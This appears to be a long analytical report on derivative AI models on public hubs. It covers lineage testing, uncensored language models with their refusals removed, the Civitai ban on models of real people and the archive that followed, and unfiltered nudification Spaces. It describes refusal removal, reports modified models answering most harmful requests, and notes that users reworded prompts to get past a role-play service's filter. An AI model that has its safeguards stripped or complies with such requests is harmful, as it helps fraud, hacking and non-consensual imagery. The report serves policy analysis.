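Comparing models' outputs instead of their weights requires only API access. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same pieces of text to continue and counts how often they choose the same next token. Any two competent models will agree on easy continuations, so the test checks whether a suspected parent and child agree significantly more often than unrelated models do.

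In an invented example, unrelated models agree on 40% of 1,000 texts, and the suspected pair agrees on 55%. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the 15-point difference is almost ten standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. If extensive fine-tuning has reduced the pair's agreement to 42%, the difference is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

Nikolic and colleagues report 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall on two collections with more than 600 models in all, meaning that 5–10% of their matches were wrong and they missed 10–20% of the true derivatives. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion weights, so the largest was about a seventh the size of Qwen3.8-27B. Imitation also causes difficulty here, but in the opposite direction, because a model that learned from another's answers may agree with it often enough to look like its descendant.

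*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (January 2026) proposes a way to check a claim that one model descends from another, not to find an unknown parent. It compares the change in weights between the supposed parent and child with the change in their knowledge, which it measures with selected test inputs. If the claim is true, the two changes should be consistent. The experiments covered image classifiers, image generators and language models, and included attempts to deceive the test. As with the other methods, success against attacks devised by researchers is weaker evidence of reliability than success against people with a reason to hide a model's origin.

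A developer could make a model's descendants easier to trace by putting a watermark into the weights before release. This mark would be the same in every copy, unlike the marks discussed in the case of Miqu, which differ for each recipient. A random 64-bit sequence has a one in 18 quintillion chance of matching a given mark exactly, but a test that tolerates damage from later changes to the weights has a higher rate of chance matches. Publishing the method for reading the mark would let people find and erase it, but if the developer keeps the method secret, nobody else can check for the mark. A watermark also doesn't help trace models already in circulation without one.

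### Three billion comparisons

These methods work best when someone already suspects that two particular models are related. Mistral's chief executive said that Miqu came from Llama 2, and a test of the weights could check that with one comparison. Suppose a tester thinks such a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the test detects 85% of related pairs but also wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs. A positive result then makes the relationship 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.01) = 98.8% likely.

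Searching the whole catalogue for undeclared parents would produce mostly false matches. Checking 3 million models against 1,000 possible parents takes 3 billion comparisons, almost all between unrelated models. At the same 1% error rate, the search would return about 30 million false matches, or ten per model. If every model had exactly one true parent on the list, the search would also find 2.55 million true matches, so only 7.8% of reported matches would be correct.

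A precision of 90–95% on a research collection therefore doesn't apply to Hugging Face. Precision depends on how common true relationships are among the pairs tested, and they are usually fairly common in research collections. To reach 90% precision in the search above, the test could report no more than about 283,000 false matches, an error rate of roughly one in 10,600. Researchers can't confirm such a low rate on a few hundred pairs. A test that makes no mistakes on 210 unrelated pairs could still have a true error rate as high as 1.4% (a standard rule puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of trials).

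Exact probabilities let the tester choose the error rate. If a match requires p to be below one in a billion, a search of 3 billion pairs should produce about three false matches. But the simple shuffling method would need at least a billion shuffled copies for each comparison to reach a p that low. The tester therefore needs a measure of similarity whose behaviour under random shuffling follows a formula, and its assumptions have to hold for 3 million models of every kind.

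Comparing fewer pairs is probably more practical. The configuration file that comes with the weights lists the number of layers and the dimensions of the matrices, which immediately rules out most possible parents. If ten candidates remain for each model, the number of comparisons falls to 30 million and false matches to 300,000. Those false matches could still mislead many people, but a second, slower test could remove most of them. Filtering by configuration fails if someone has altered the model's architecture, as Meta did when it cut down the larger Llama model.

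Checking the declared parents takes even less computation. If 37.6% of 3 million models name one base model each, that makes about 1.1 million comparisons, and most of the declarations are probably true. A hub could check each declaration at upload and mark the relationships it confirms. This would not make it easier to find people who conceal a parent, but it would expose mistakes and make honest uploaders' information more reliable.

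### Capability after further training

A model's parent doesn't determine how it behaves, so even a complete and correct family tree would leave the most important question open. Stanford needed three hours to turn LLaMA, which continued text, into Alpaca, which followed instructions. People who remove a model's refusals start from the same parents as everyone else, so a model that refuses to help with a crime may have the same parent as one that agrees.

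Lineage is still useful. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used base model, the tree shows which derivatives to examine first. A parent's size and original training also give a rough idea of what knowledge its descendants are likely to contain. But lineage can't replace testing the derivative itself.

An ordinary test shows how a model behaves as published. The model may refuse a dangerous request because it lacks the knowledge, or because someone has trained it to refuse despite having the knowledge, and its score may be the same either way. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because the next owner can train the model further, and a few thousand examples may be enough to bring out abilities that the test didn't detect. A few developers have tried to measure these abilities before release by training their own models to be harmful.

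Doing the same for the whole catalogue would cost far more than testing each model once. A rough estimate needs some assumptions:

- One test of a published model takes one hour on one data-centre processor.
- Fine-tuning takes 24 processor-hours, as it did for Alpaca, and the tester then repeats the one-hour test.
- A processor costs $4 an hour, about what Stanford's figures imply.
- A thorough tester tries five different kinds of further training, since nobody knows in advance what a later owner will want.

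| Models tested | As published | After one fine-tune | After each of five fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 million | $12 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| The most downloaded 1.5% (45,000) | $180,000 | $4.5 million | $22.5 million |

The ratios are more reliable than the totals. Most models on the site are probably smaller than Alpaca, and so cheaper to fine-tune, since Hugging Face reports that the median downloaded model had 406 million weights in 2025. The largest open-weight models of 2026, with up to 2.78 trillion weights, would cost far more. The estimate also leaves out the staff needed to design the tests, repair files that don't run and keep the deliberately harmful versions secure.

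The catalogue also grows by 2,400 models a day. Testing each new model as published would take 100 processors running around the clock, and testing each after one fine-tune would take 2,500. Running 100 processors would be a modest expense for Hugging Face, which Nvidia valued at almost $13 billion, and the company could also afford 2,500.

Testing only popular models avoids most of the cost of testing every model and still covers nearly all downloads. But it would miss a model that a few people use to do great harm, and every model on the day of its release, when nobody has downloaded it yet. It could also miss a model that is popular elsewhere, because Hugging Face doesn't count downloads from other hubs or by torrent.

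Testers could also save money by concentrating on base models. Someone who wants to train a model toward harm can usually start from the base model as easily as from one of its derivatives, so thorough tests of the base model cover much of what the derivatives could become. Testing 1,000 base models after five fine-tunes each would cost $500,000 on the assumptions above, or $50 million if each fine-tune required 100 times as much computing as Alpaca. Testers could then reserve the expensive tests of derivatives for those whose makers had added substantial new knowledge or combined several parent models. But to identify those, they would need to know each derivative's parents and training data, and the model card is often the only place where anyone could have recorded the data.

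## Language models with their refusals removed

An uncensored model is a derivative from which someone has deliberately removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba train this tendency into their models before release, so it is stored in the weights, where later owners can alter it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Model cards often leave out how a derivative differs from its parent, but the makers of uncensored models usually advertise the change.

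People search for these models using words such as "uncensored", so uploaders put those words in titles and tags. This makes the models easier to find and count than most other derivatives.

### Producers and redistributors

The most detailed survey is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They then had an AI model, GPT-5, sort the 17,727 repositories they found. It rejected 30% as irrelevant and divided the other 12,360 into four groups:

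- 3,471 original uncensored models
- 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly quantised
- 547 merges
- 178 datasets for training models to be harmful

Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. Telling originals from copies is probably the hardest part, because the person who modified a model and the person who repackaged it may describe it in almost the same words. If GPT-5 mistook 500 copies for originals, there would really be 2.9 copies per original instead of the reported 2.4.

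At least 1,055 accounts produced originals and at least 1,011 repackaged them. Only 24% of the producers also repackaged models. Most producers (61%) published a single model, and the 22 most active made 31% of the originals.

Redistribution is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 4,205 copies, or 52% of the total. The largest made 2,905 of these. It accepts public requests and automates much of its work. The second made 936 and seems to have chosen models by keywords in their descriptions. The third made 364, but uncensored models are about 1.4% of the more than 26,000 models it has converted.

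These quantised copies matter because many of the originals are too large for home computers. Quantising also doesn't seem to restore the refusals. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests to a sample of quantised uncensored models and to the models they came from. The quantised models answered 68% of the requests, compared with 72% for the originals.

Production rose sharply after someone released a program in late 2025 that automates the removal of refusals, which had previously required some knowledge of how models work internally. Producers published an average of 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers grew from about 640 to 1,055.

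The program probably caused most, but not all, of this increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, the program produced about 183 originals a month. The remaining 155 a month, made in other or unidentified ways, are still well above the earlier average of 89. The number may also have been growing before the release, which an average would not show. But there is no indication of how 21% of all originals were made, so the program may be responsible for more than 10a Labs could attribute to it.

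Producers mostly modify whichever models are popular. The share of new uncensored repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed near half. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese total, which is expected because it has the most derivatives of every kind. 10a Labs attributes the shift to availability rather than a preference for Chinese models, and some of the most prolific producers still work mainly with Western ones.

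### Why published counts differ

Published figures for uncensored language models on Hugging Face range from about 6,500 to more than 15,000. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports the lowest figure, more than 6,500 models carrying one of three tags in July 2026. Lin and colleagues obtained the highest, 15,732 models, by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored", before they had classified any of the results.

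| Source | Data from | What it counts | Total | Compressed copies included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models judged to lack safeguards | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Language models matching 18 search terms | 8,608 | About half |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 | 8,164 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags | Over 6,500 | Not stated |

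Copies explain much of the difference. Without them, the count by Lin and colleagues falls to 2,951, and 10a Labs' count falls to 4,018 originals and merges. Counts of this size are better for estimating how many distinct models exist, while the larger totals are better for estimating how many pages a hub would have to review.

The studies also define these models differently. 10a Labs counts a model only if someone intentionally removed its safeguards, while Lin and colleagues count any model without adequate safeguards, including those that never had any. The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1. Mistral released it without training it to refuse, so its popularity is not evidence of demand for models with their refusals removed. Sokhansanj's search terms include "roleplay", which describes a use and may bring in models whose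 refusals were not removed.

Lin and colleagues could also identify uncensored models that were not labelled as such. They started with 1,218 models whose descriptions indicated that they were uncensored and 1,218 whose developers described safety training. Among 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, they then linked any two items when one had been used to make the other. They trained a neural network to classify each item from its own description and those of the linked items. For example, if a model's description doesn't mention safeguards but lists a training dataset full of harmful answers, the network can classify the model as probably uncensored.

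This method matched about 99% of the labels on models left out of its training data. However, the labels came from descriptions, so uncensored models that aren't described as such may be harder to identify. The researchers also ran 84 of the models they had identified as uncensored and judged that all 84 were.

Uncensored models are a small part of Hugging Face by any of these counts. The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's study were about 0.4% of the models on the site. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, compared with 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

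### Copies and the chance of removal

10a Labs argues that redistribution makes uncensored models persist, because deleting the original leaves the copies in place. Each original has 2.4 copies on average. One producer's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies on other people's accounts, or 9.4 each.

A simple calculation shows how much protection this could give. Suppose a hub tries to remove a model and its n copies, and succeeds with each file 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one file remains is

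P = 1 − 0.9^(n + 1)

A model without copies has a 10% chance of surviving. The chance is 30% with 2.4 copies and 67% with 9.4. The 30% figure is somewhat too high for a typical collection of models, because copies are unevenly distributed and each additional copy helps less than the one before. If three quarters of the originals had no copies and the rest had 9.6 each, the average would still be 2.4, but only 24% of the models would survive.

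The assumption that copies disappear independently is a larger problem. If Hugging Face closed the three largest redistributing accounts, 4,205 copies would disappear together, leaving 1.1 per original. The chance of survival would fall from 30% to 20%. For the producer with 9.4 copies per model, it would fall from 67% to 44%, assuming the three accounts made the same share of that producer's copies as of all copies.

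The second-largest account and its models, about 11% of all the copies in the survey, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. It is unclear from the report whether the company or the account's owner removed them.

A hub could also remove all the copies of a model in one decision. Most redistributors name the parent model in the title or model card because their users search for it, so one query would find many of the copies. Comparing weights could find others, since rounding changes each weight only slightly. If the hub had a 90% chance of finding and removing the whole group, there would be a 10% chance that any copy would remain, however many there were.

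Copies on other sites protect a model better than more copies on the same site, because a different company decides whether to remove the model from each site. Lin and colleagues found that a third of their uncensored models had spread to five other platforms. One copy on each of six platforms may protect a model better than ten copies on one platform. If each of the six platforms decided separately, with a 90% chance of removal, the model would remain on at least one of them 47% of the time.

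Closing the third-largest redistributor's account would also remove more than 25,000 models that 10a Labs did not identify as uncensored, and the people who use them would lose access. Removing only the uncensored files would avoid this, but someone would have to identify them first.

Both calculations, with and without independence, leave out private downloads. Hugging Face cannot delete a file from someone's home computer, so the model survives if even one person has kept a copy. The percentages above only describe whether a stranger could still find it on a hub.

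Private owners can also upload the model again. If 1,000 people have kept it and each has a one in 1,000 chance of republishing it after a removal, the chance that it reappears is 63%. If each has a one in 200 chance, that rises to more than 99%. A popular model will probably come back, but one with a handful of users may not. Sokhansanj found that five accounts received 60.6% of all downloads of uncensored models, so many models from other accounts may have few private owners.

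Nobody has yet tested 10a Labs' claim by trying to remove these models systematically. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face does not look for them and acts only when users report them. Only 16.5% of the models in their study carried the label "Not-For-All-Audiences", which warns visitors but leaves the files available. So far, uncensored models have probably persisted on the site mainly because Hugging Face lets them stay.

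### Compliance and real help

Removing refusals makes models answer many more harmful requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones with 50 prompts on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and breaches of regulations. He wrote the prompts with the help of an AI model and avoided published test sets, which the makers of uncensored models might have used in training. GPT-5 graded the answers. In a sample of 300, it classified 99.7% as compliant or non-compliant in the same way as Sokhansanj.

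In the October 2025 journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. The preprint, published a month earlier, reported 18.8% and 74.1%, and 10a Labs quotes the latter figure. Both versions show a large effect, but a comparison of modified and unmodified models should take both numbers from the same version.

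One unmodified model, made by DeepSeek, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Some of the prompts tested Chinese rules on social stability, and many people outside China would not consider answers to them harmful. The modified models did not comply with a fifth of the requests, mostly because they still refused.

Smaller models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. The test counted even partial answers as compliance and did not measure whether they would work, so similar compliance rates don't mean that the answers were equally useful. Lin and colleagues had other AI models rate how harmful the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Uncensored models averaged about 4.2 and censored ones about 1.9, but an AI model may also give a high rating to an answer that sounds dangerous but is wrong.

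The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark of terrorist misuse should be read with the same caution. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines compliance in the benchmark as doing what the user asked. This measures how readily a model responds to such requests, but the danger of an attack depends more on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. A model that complies may give instructions that fail or that anyone could find in a library. The Center adds that removing refusals can measurably reduce a model's performance, especially in the largest models, where the results are uncertain.

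Measuring uplift requires testing how people perform with a model, as well as how the model responds to prompts. For example, researchers could give one group an uncensored model and another group only a search engine, then compare how well they complete a harmless task that needs similar skills to a harmful one. Neither Sokhansanj nor Lin and colleagues ran such an experiment, so their results cannot show how many additional crimes uncensored models make possible.

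However, a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests can do harm even if it provides no new knowledge. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Sam Hunter, a senior scientist at the terrorism research centre NCITE, described models that respond cheerfully to someone who wants to build a bomb. He worried that such a model might encourage a person who has no other social contact. An experiment that measured only technical success would not detect this effect.

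Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, suggest that an uncensored model could also be highly capable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks on Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos, Anthropic's own restricted model, succeeded in 56. Anthropic also removed GLM-5.3's refusals and found that it then refused only 6% of harmful requests.

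A freely available model nearly as capable as Mythos that almost never refuses would be a serious concern. But the attack and refusal results come from separate tests, so they do not show that the modified model kept all of its skill. The attacks also took place in an isolated test environment and, as Stokel-Walker explains, used known vulnerabilities. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. Tom's Hardware adds that running the modified model at a useful speed would take enormous computing power, which would exclude most hobbyists but not a well-funded criminal group.

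### Applications and legitimate uses

10a Labs also searched GitHub and identified 1,643 programs that included an uncensored model, recommended one or used one by default. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers had designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of the programs, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each.

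Lin and colleagues had reached a very different result with a smaller collection. Two security professionals reviewed the repositories by hand and found 229 that used uncensored models. They classed only 14 (6%) as malicious, 11 of them for adult role-play and 3 for adult stories, and described most of the rest as benign. One of the 14 imitated Hitler's way of speaking and produced toxic speeches on request. The programs on GitHub may have become more dangerous since, but different search terms and definitions could also explain the gap. 10a Labs had no separate category for harmless programs, so even an ordinary document reader that uses an uncensored model counts as ambiguous.

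Most of the programs seem to have few users. Together they had about 11,600 stars, an average of about seven each, and more than a third of the stars went to programs built on one producer's models. New programs appeared at a rate of about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the release of the program that automates the removal of refusals. 10a Labs attributes the increase to a separate model registry that lets developers install a model with one command. That registry is mentioned by 43% of the programs, while 14% mention downloads from Hugging Face.

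Commercial services offer some of the clearest evidence of misuse. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. Of these applications, 37 offered role-play with sexual or other adult content, and 10 helped with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users. It had begun to delete prompts that involved the sexual abuse of children, but some users reworded theirs to evade its rules. The researchers also found 32 posts on three criminal forums that promoted services based on uncensored models or explained how to set one up.

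The same models have legitimate uses. An AI security executive told Michigan Public that they help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter said police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. A security team that wants to test its staff with fraudulent emails needs a model that will write convincing ones. Lin and colleagues found 390 models described as useful for medical advice or anatomy. They listed these uses among the models' "malicious functionalities", although a medical student could have good reason to want frank answers.

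Hugging Face had a similar problem in July 2026 while defending its systems against an attacker. A leading commercial model refused to help, so the company turned to an open-weight model from Zhipu AI (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). The case shows that refusals can obstruct defenders during an attack. It is weaker evidence that everyone needs access to uncensored models, because a commercial developer could instead verify security teams and give them a version that refuses less.

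### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but it is unclear whether this covers uncensored models. Lin and colleagues treat uploading one as a violation, while Stokel-Walker points out that a model without refusals was not necessarily designed for attacks.

According to Stokel-Walker, the modified GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face took down in early October 2026 had a name that advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, the same uploader still had another version of GLM-5.3 on the site. Its refusals had also been removed, but its name did not mention attacks. Users had to accept certain conditions before downloading it. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

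If the two versions behave similarly, Hugging Face removed the one with the more incriminating description and left the same capability available. It did not remove every model with an incriminating description, however. Stokel-Walker found others on the site that their makers advertised for offensive hacking, including one they claimed to have tested by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it removed one model and kept others.

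Judging models by their stated purpose takes little effort, spares researchers who need a model without refusals, and stops Hugging Face from promoting tools for crime. But an uploader can comply by changing a few words. If the site enforced the rule more strictly, uploaders would probably choose blander names, and the keyword searches behind most of the counts above would find fewer of their models.

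Judging models by what they do would require testing both whether they comply with harmful requests and how well they carry them out. A small model that accepts a request for ransomware but cannot produce a working program is much less dangerous than a modified GLM-5.3, even if neither refuses anything. Hugging Face could limit such tests to derivatives of the most capable base models, which are far fewer than the thousands of uncensored models on the site. It would still have to decide what to do with a capable model that both criminals and security researchers want. Requiring users to identify themselves before downloading would deter some criminals, but anyone who passed the check could share the file.

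The people Stokel-Walker interviewed disagree about how much difference taking down these models would make. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering finished models to everyone. The developer of a program that removes refusals says it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to explain how refusals work inside a model, said he felt "a bit torn". Since late 2025, automation has let people with little technical knowledge make their own uncensored models, which reduces the difference Woodward describes. They still need a suitable base model and enough hardware to modify it, so taking down finished models would inconvenience owners of ordinary computers more than organised groups.

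## Image models of real people: the Civitai ban and what followed

In May 2025 Civitai, a model hub for image generators, banned every model made to depict a real person. It deleted tens of thousands of files in the largest known attempt to remove one kind of derivative from a hub. Most of the files were adapters, which change a base model when loaded with it. With an adapter trained on photographs of an actress, an image generator can show her in any scene the user describes. Some people used these adapters to make portraits or fan art, and others to make sexual images of people who had not consented.

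### The models before the ban

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted 34,439 models that Civitai users had tagged "Celebrity" at the end of 2024. These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times, an average of about 433 each. The first appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai launched, and users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024.

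To find out whom such models depict, the researchers collected a smaller set from Civitai and Hugging Face. They searched for models named after two popular families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, left out those with few downloads, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. Of these, 2,083 depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women, judging by their names. That percentage applies only to the smaller set, not the full 34,439, but 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models also depicted women.

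It is harder to tell how many of the models people used to make sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and relied on what uploaders wrote. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and only 0.1% had "nsfw", a common label for sexual content. But uploaders had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people. The site judged a model by the example images on its page, so a model could stay up if those images were decent, even when its description said that the training images were not.

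Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used a different label, Civitai's own flag for models of real people, and found 33,804 adapters, 15% of all adapters on the site. They had three language models identify the person each adapter depicted from its name and tags, and kept only the cases where the answers agreed, which left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both men and women, and adult performers were the second largest among women.

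This method can only identify people with a public record, so it reveals little about private individuals, at least some of whom were also targeted. Hawkins and colleagues found a "Celebrity" with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, and 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes a reward that a Civitai user offered for a model of someone with no significant public presence online.

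The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of these accounts had uploaded just one, while the most active had uploaded 975. Tips from other users totaled only about $1,500, or 4 cents per model, so most of the makers were probably not doing it for the money, although Civitai itself was a business.

### The payment processors

Civitai sold a virtual currency for real money, so it needed a payment processor, a company that handles card payments for websites. In early May 2025 it tried to satisfy its processor by banning several kinds of sexual content, making models of real people harder to find and stopping their makers from earning money from them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. On 20 May Civitai announced that the processor had cut it off anyway, as Maiberg (2025) reports in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content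 Deals Major Blow*.

The ban followed two days later. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls it "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and adds that the site had to finish the removal that week. The rule covered any real person, famous or not, clothed or not. It also covered film characters if the model reproduced the actor's face, as with Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might allow some models to return.

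Payment processors could force this change because a site that can't take cards loses most of its income at once, while a processor that drops the site loses one customer among many and avoids a risk to its reputation. Switching processors helps only if the new one is less strict, and Civitai's prospective partners made the same kind of demand. Tensor.Art, a competing hub, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Journalists had been reporting on the abuse of Civitai's models since 2023, but their coverage had not led to a ban.

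Civitai also cited the EU's AI Act and the American Take It Down Act as reasons for the ban. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week, prohibits publishing non-consensual intimate images. Neither law required Civitai to delete harmless portraits, so the processors' deadline better explains the ban's timing and breadth, though the processors may have been reacting to the same laws.

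This is a troubling way to decide what a hub may host, though many people will be glad that somebody acted. Civitai didn't name the companies involved, so uploaders couldn't check what those companies had demanded or appeal to them. The ban also removed models with legitimate uses, including two of Vladimir Putin, which people might well want to use to mock him.

### The archive on Hugging Face

Users began saving models in early May, when Civitai first mentioned pressure from its payment processor. They organised the work on Discord, a chat service, but Civitai removed many files sooner than they had expected. One member told Maiberg that "many thousands" could no longer be backed up.

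By July they had put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, 404 Media found. Wagner and Cetinic's data showed that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000. That is more than either earlier count, partly because users kept uploading models until May. So about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. They probably accounted for more than a tenth of the downloads, since people tend to save popular files first.

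The archivists gave the copies generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find them. A separate website served as the catalogue, where users could look up a model by its old name, old Civitai address or hash and find a page with example images and links to the copies.

Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find the files. Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a list of the deleted models and their hashes. A hub can automatically compare such a list with its own files, whatever their names, which would have identified every exact copy. Uploaders could have responded by altering the files slightly, but then their own catalogue would no longer have matched the old hashes.

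Hugging Face seems to have acted mainly on complaints. In July 2025, while reporting *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer sent the company a list of models, including one for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others, including a video model of the same actress, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. A spokesperson said staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, but didn't answer when asked whether the company looked for such models itself.

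Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (June 2026) found that the model of the teenage-looking actress was gone. Most of the accounts from the earlier investigation still existed, though they had lost some or all of their models. But many other models for making pornography of famous women remained, and one user had more than a dozen that targeted political figures, including sitting members of Congress.

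The wording of the rules may be part of the difficulty. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented" and conclude that all the models of identifiable people in their study probably break it. 404 Media read the policy in July 2025 and found that it explicitly forbade sexual content made without consent, but not models of identifiable people. By 404 Media's reading, an adapter that only reproduces a face is allowed until someone shows that it is meant for making sexual content without consent.

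### Deleted models and newer methods in 2026

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a section of 4chan where people ask strangers to make sexual images of a person they name or show in a photograph. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected 24,105 such images and videos. They also followed links that users had posted there and in guides, and found 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual. One archive, which they do not name, supplied 98.7% of these. Of the models they found through it, 63% had been deleted from the original hub at least once but were still available.

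This shows that deletion often fails to keep a model from people determined to get it. The 63% figure is not an estimate of how many deleted models survive, because nobody posts links to a model that has disappeared. Because these users depend on one archive, closing it would probably cause them considerable trouble, at least until someone built another.

The study gives a more serious reason to doubt the ban, because the person was not a celebrity in 55.8% of the images and videos. Earlier studies had put the figure at 4.7%, but some of them covered a site that allowed only celebrities, so the difference doesn't measure a change over time. The researchers used an AI model to decide who was a celebrity, and it was right for 88 of 100 test images. If all its mistakes went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%, but even 44% would mean many private victims.

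Private people became easier to target because newer methods need fewer photographs. Training an adapter for one person takes at least 20 or so, which are easy to find for an actress but not for most people. General image and video models can now work from a single photograph, without an adapter. Removing adapters of named people therefore protects mainly those who are famous. None of these studies compared the number of abusive images before and after May 2025, so it is unclear whether the ban reduced it.

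### Filtering a running tool

Hugging Face also lets people use image models in the browser, through Spaces. Whoever runs a model can check every request and every finished image, while a hub that only hosts the file can only delete its own copy. Civitai had checked its own image generator in this way long before the ban. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Civitai blocked requests that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms.

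Few Spaces have such filters. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research organisation AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to review the code of the most popular Spaces that produce images or video. It found checks on finished images in only 3% of them and checks on requests in none, though it may have missed filters in outside services that a Space relies on.

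The researchers therefore also tested the models themselves. They took nine that powered the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces, gave each an AI-generated picture of a person and prompted it in plain words to undress the person. Seven of the nine did so. The other two might have done so too if the researchers had disguised the request.

They then set up their own image-editing Spaces as decoys, which recorded what users submitted but always returned an error message instead of an image. In one week the decoys received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages.

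| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| To undress or sexualise a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all submissions | 39 |

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. That may be too confident, since people with sexual requests would be over-represented if they were more likely than others to reword a request and try again after an error message. The researchers recorded nothing that could identify users, so they could count only submissions, not people. An AI model sorted the requests, and it is unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. Still, the 53 requests that involved minors are alarming for a single week on a few unadvertised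 pages.

Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about these findings on 30 July, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the U.S. Congress. She noted that the company had reportedly admitted a "gap" in the safeguards of some developers, but had said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan images across the whole platform. She asked what the company had tried and what had prevented it.

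The company has a point, since other people write the Spaces and each handles requests in its own way. But instead of using one filter for all 1.5 million Spaces, it could require a filter in the most popular image-editing ones and hide those that lack one. Several developers already use a free program that blocks explicit images. Such filters would also block some images of consenting adults, because a filter can't tell whether the person agreed.

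*LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hubs edit an adapter before publishing it, as an alternative to hosting it unchanged or removing it. The edited adapter still reproduces a face or style but works badly for content its owner has ruled out. The edit takes about 14 seconds, which is fast enough for a busy hub. The proposal suits people, such as models or photographers, who want to share an adapter of their own face safely. It is less useful against uploaders who want the adapter to be abused, since they can publish the unedited file elsewhere, and it does not affect existing copies.

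### Child sexual abuse imagery

In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and works to have it removed, examined AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum over a month. Analysts assessed 11,108 of the 20,254 images and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. The charity warned that offenders could download all the software they needed and produce images offline, where nobody could detect them.

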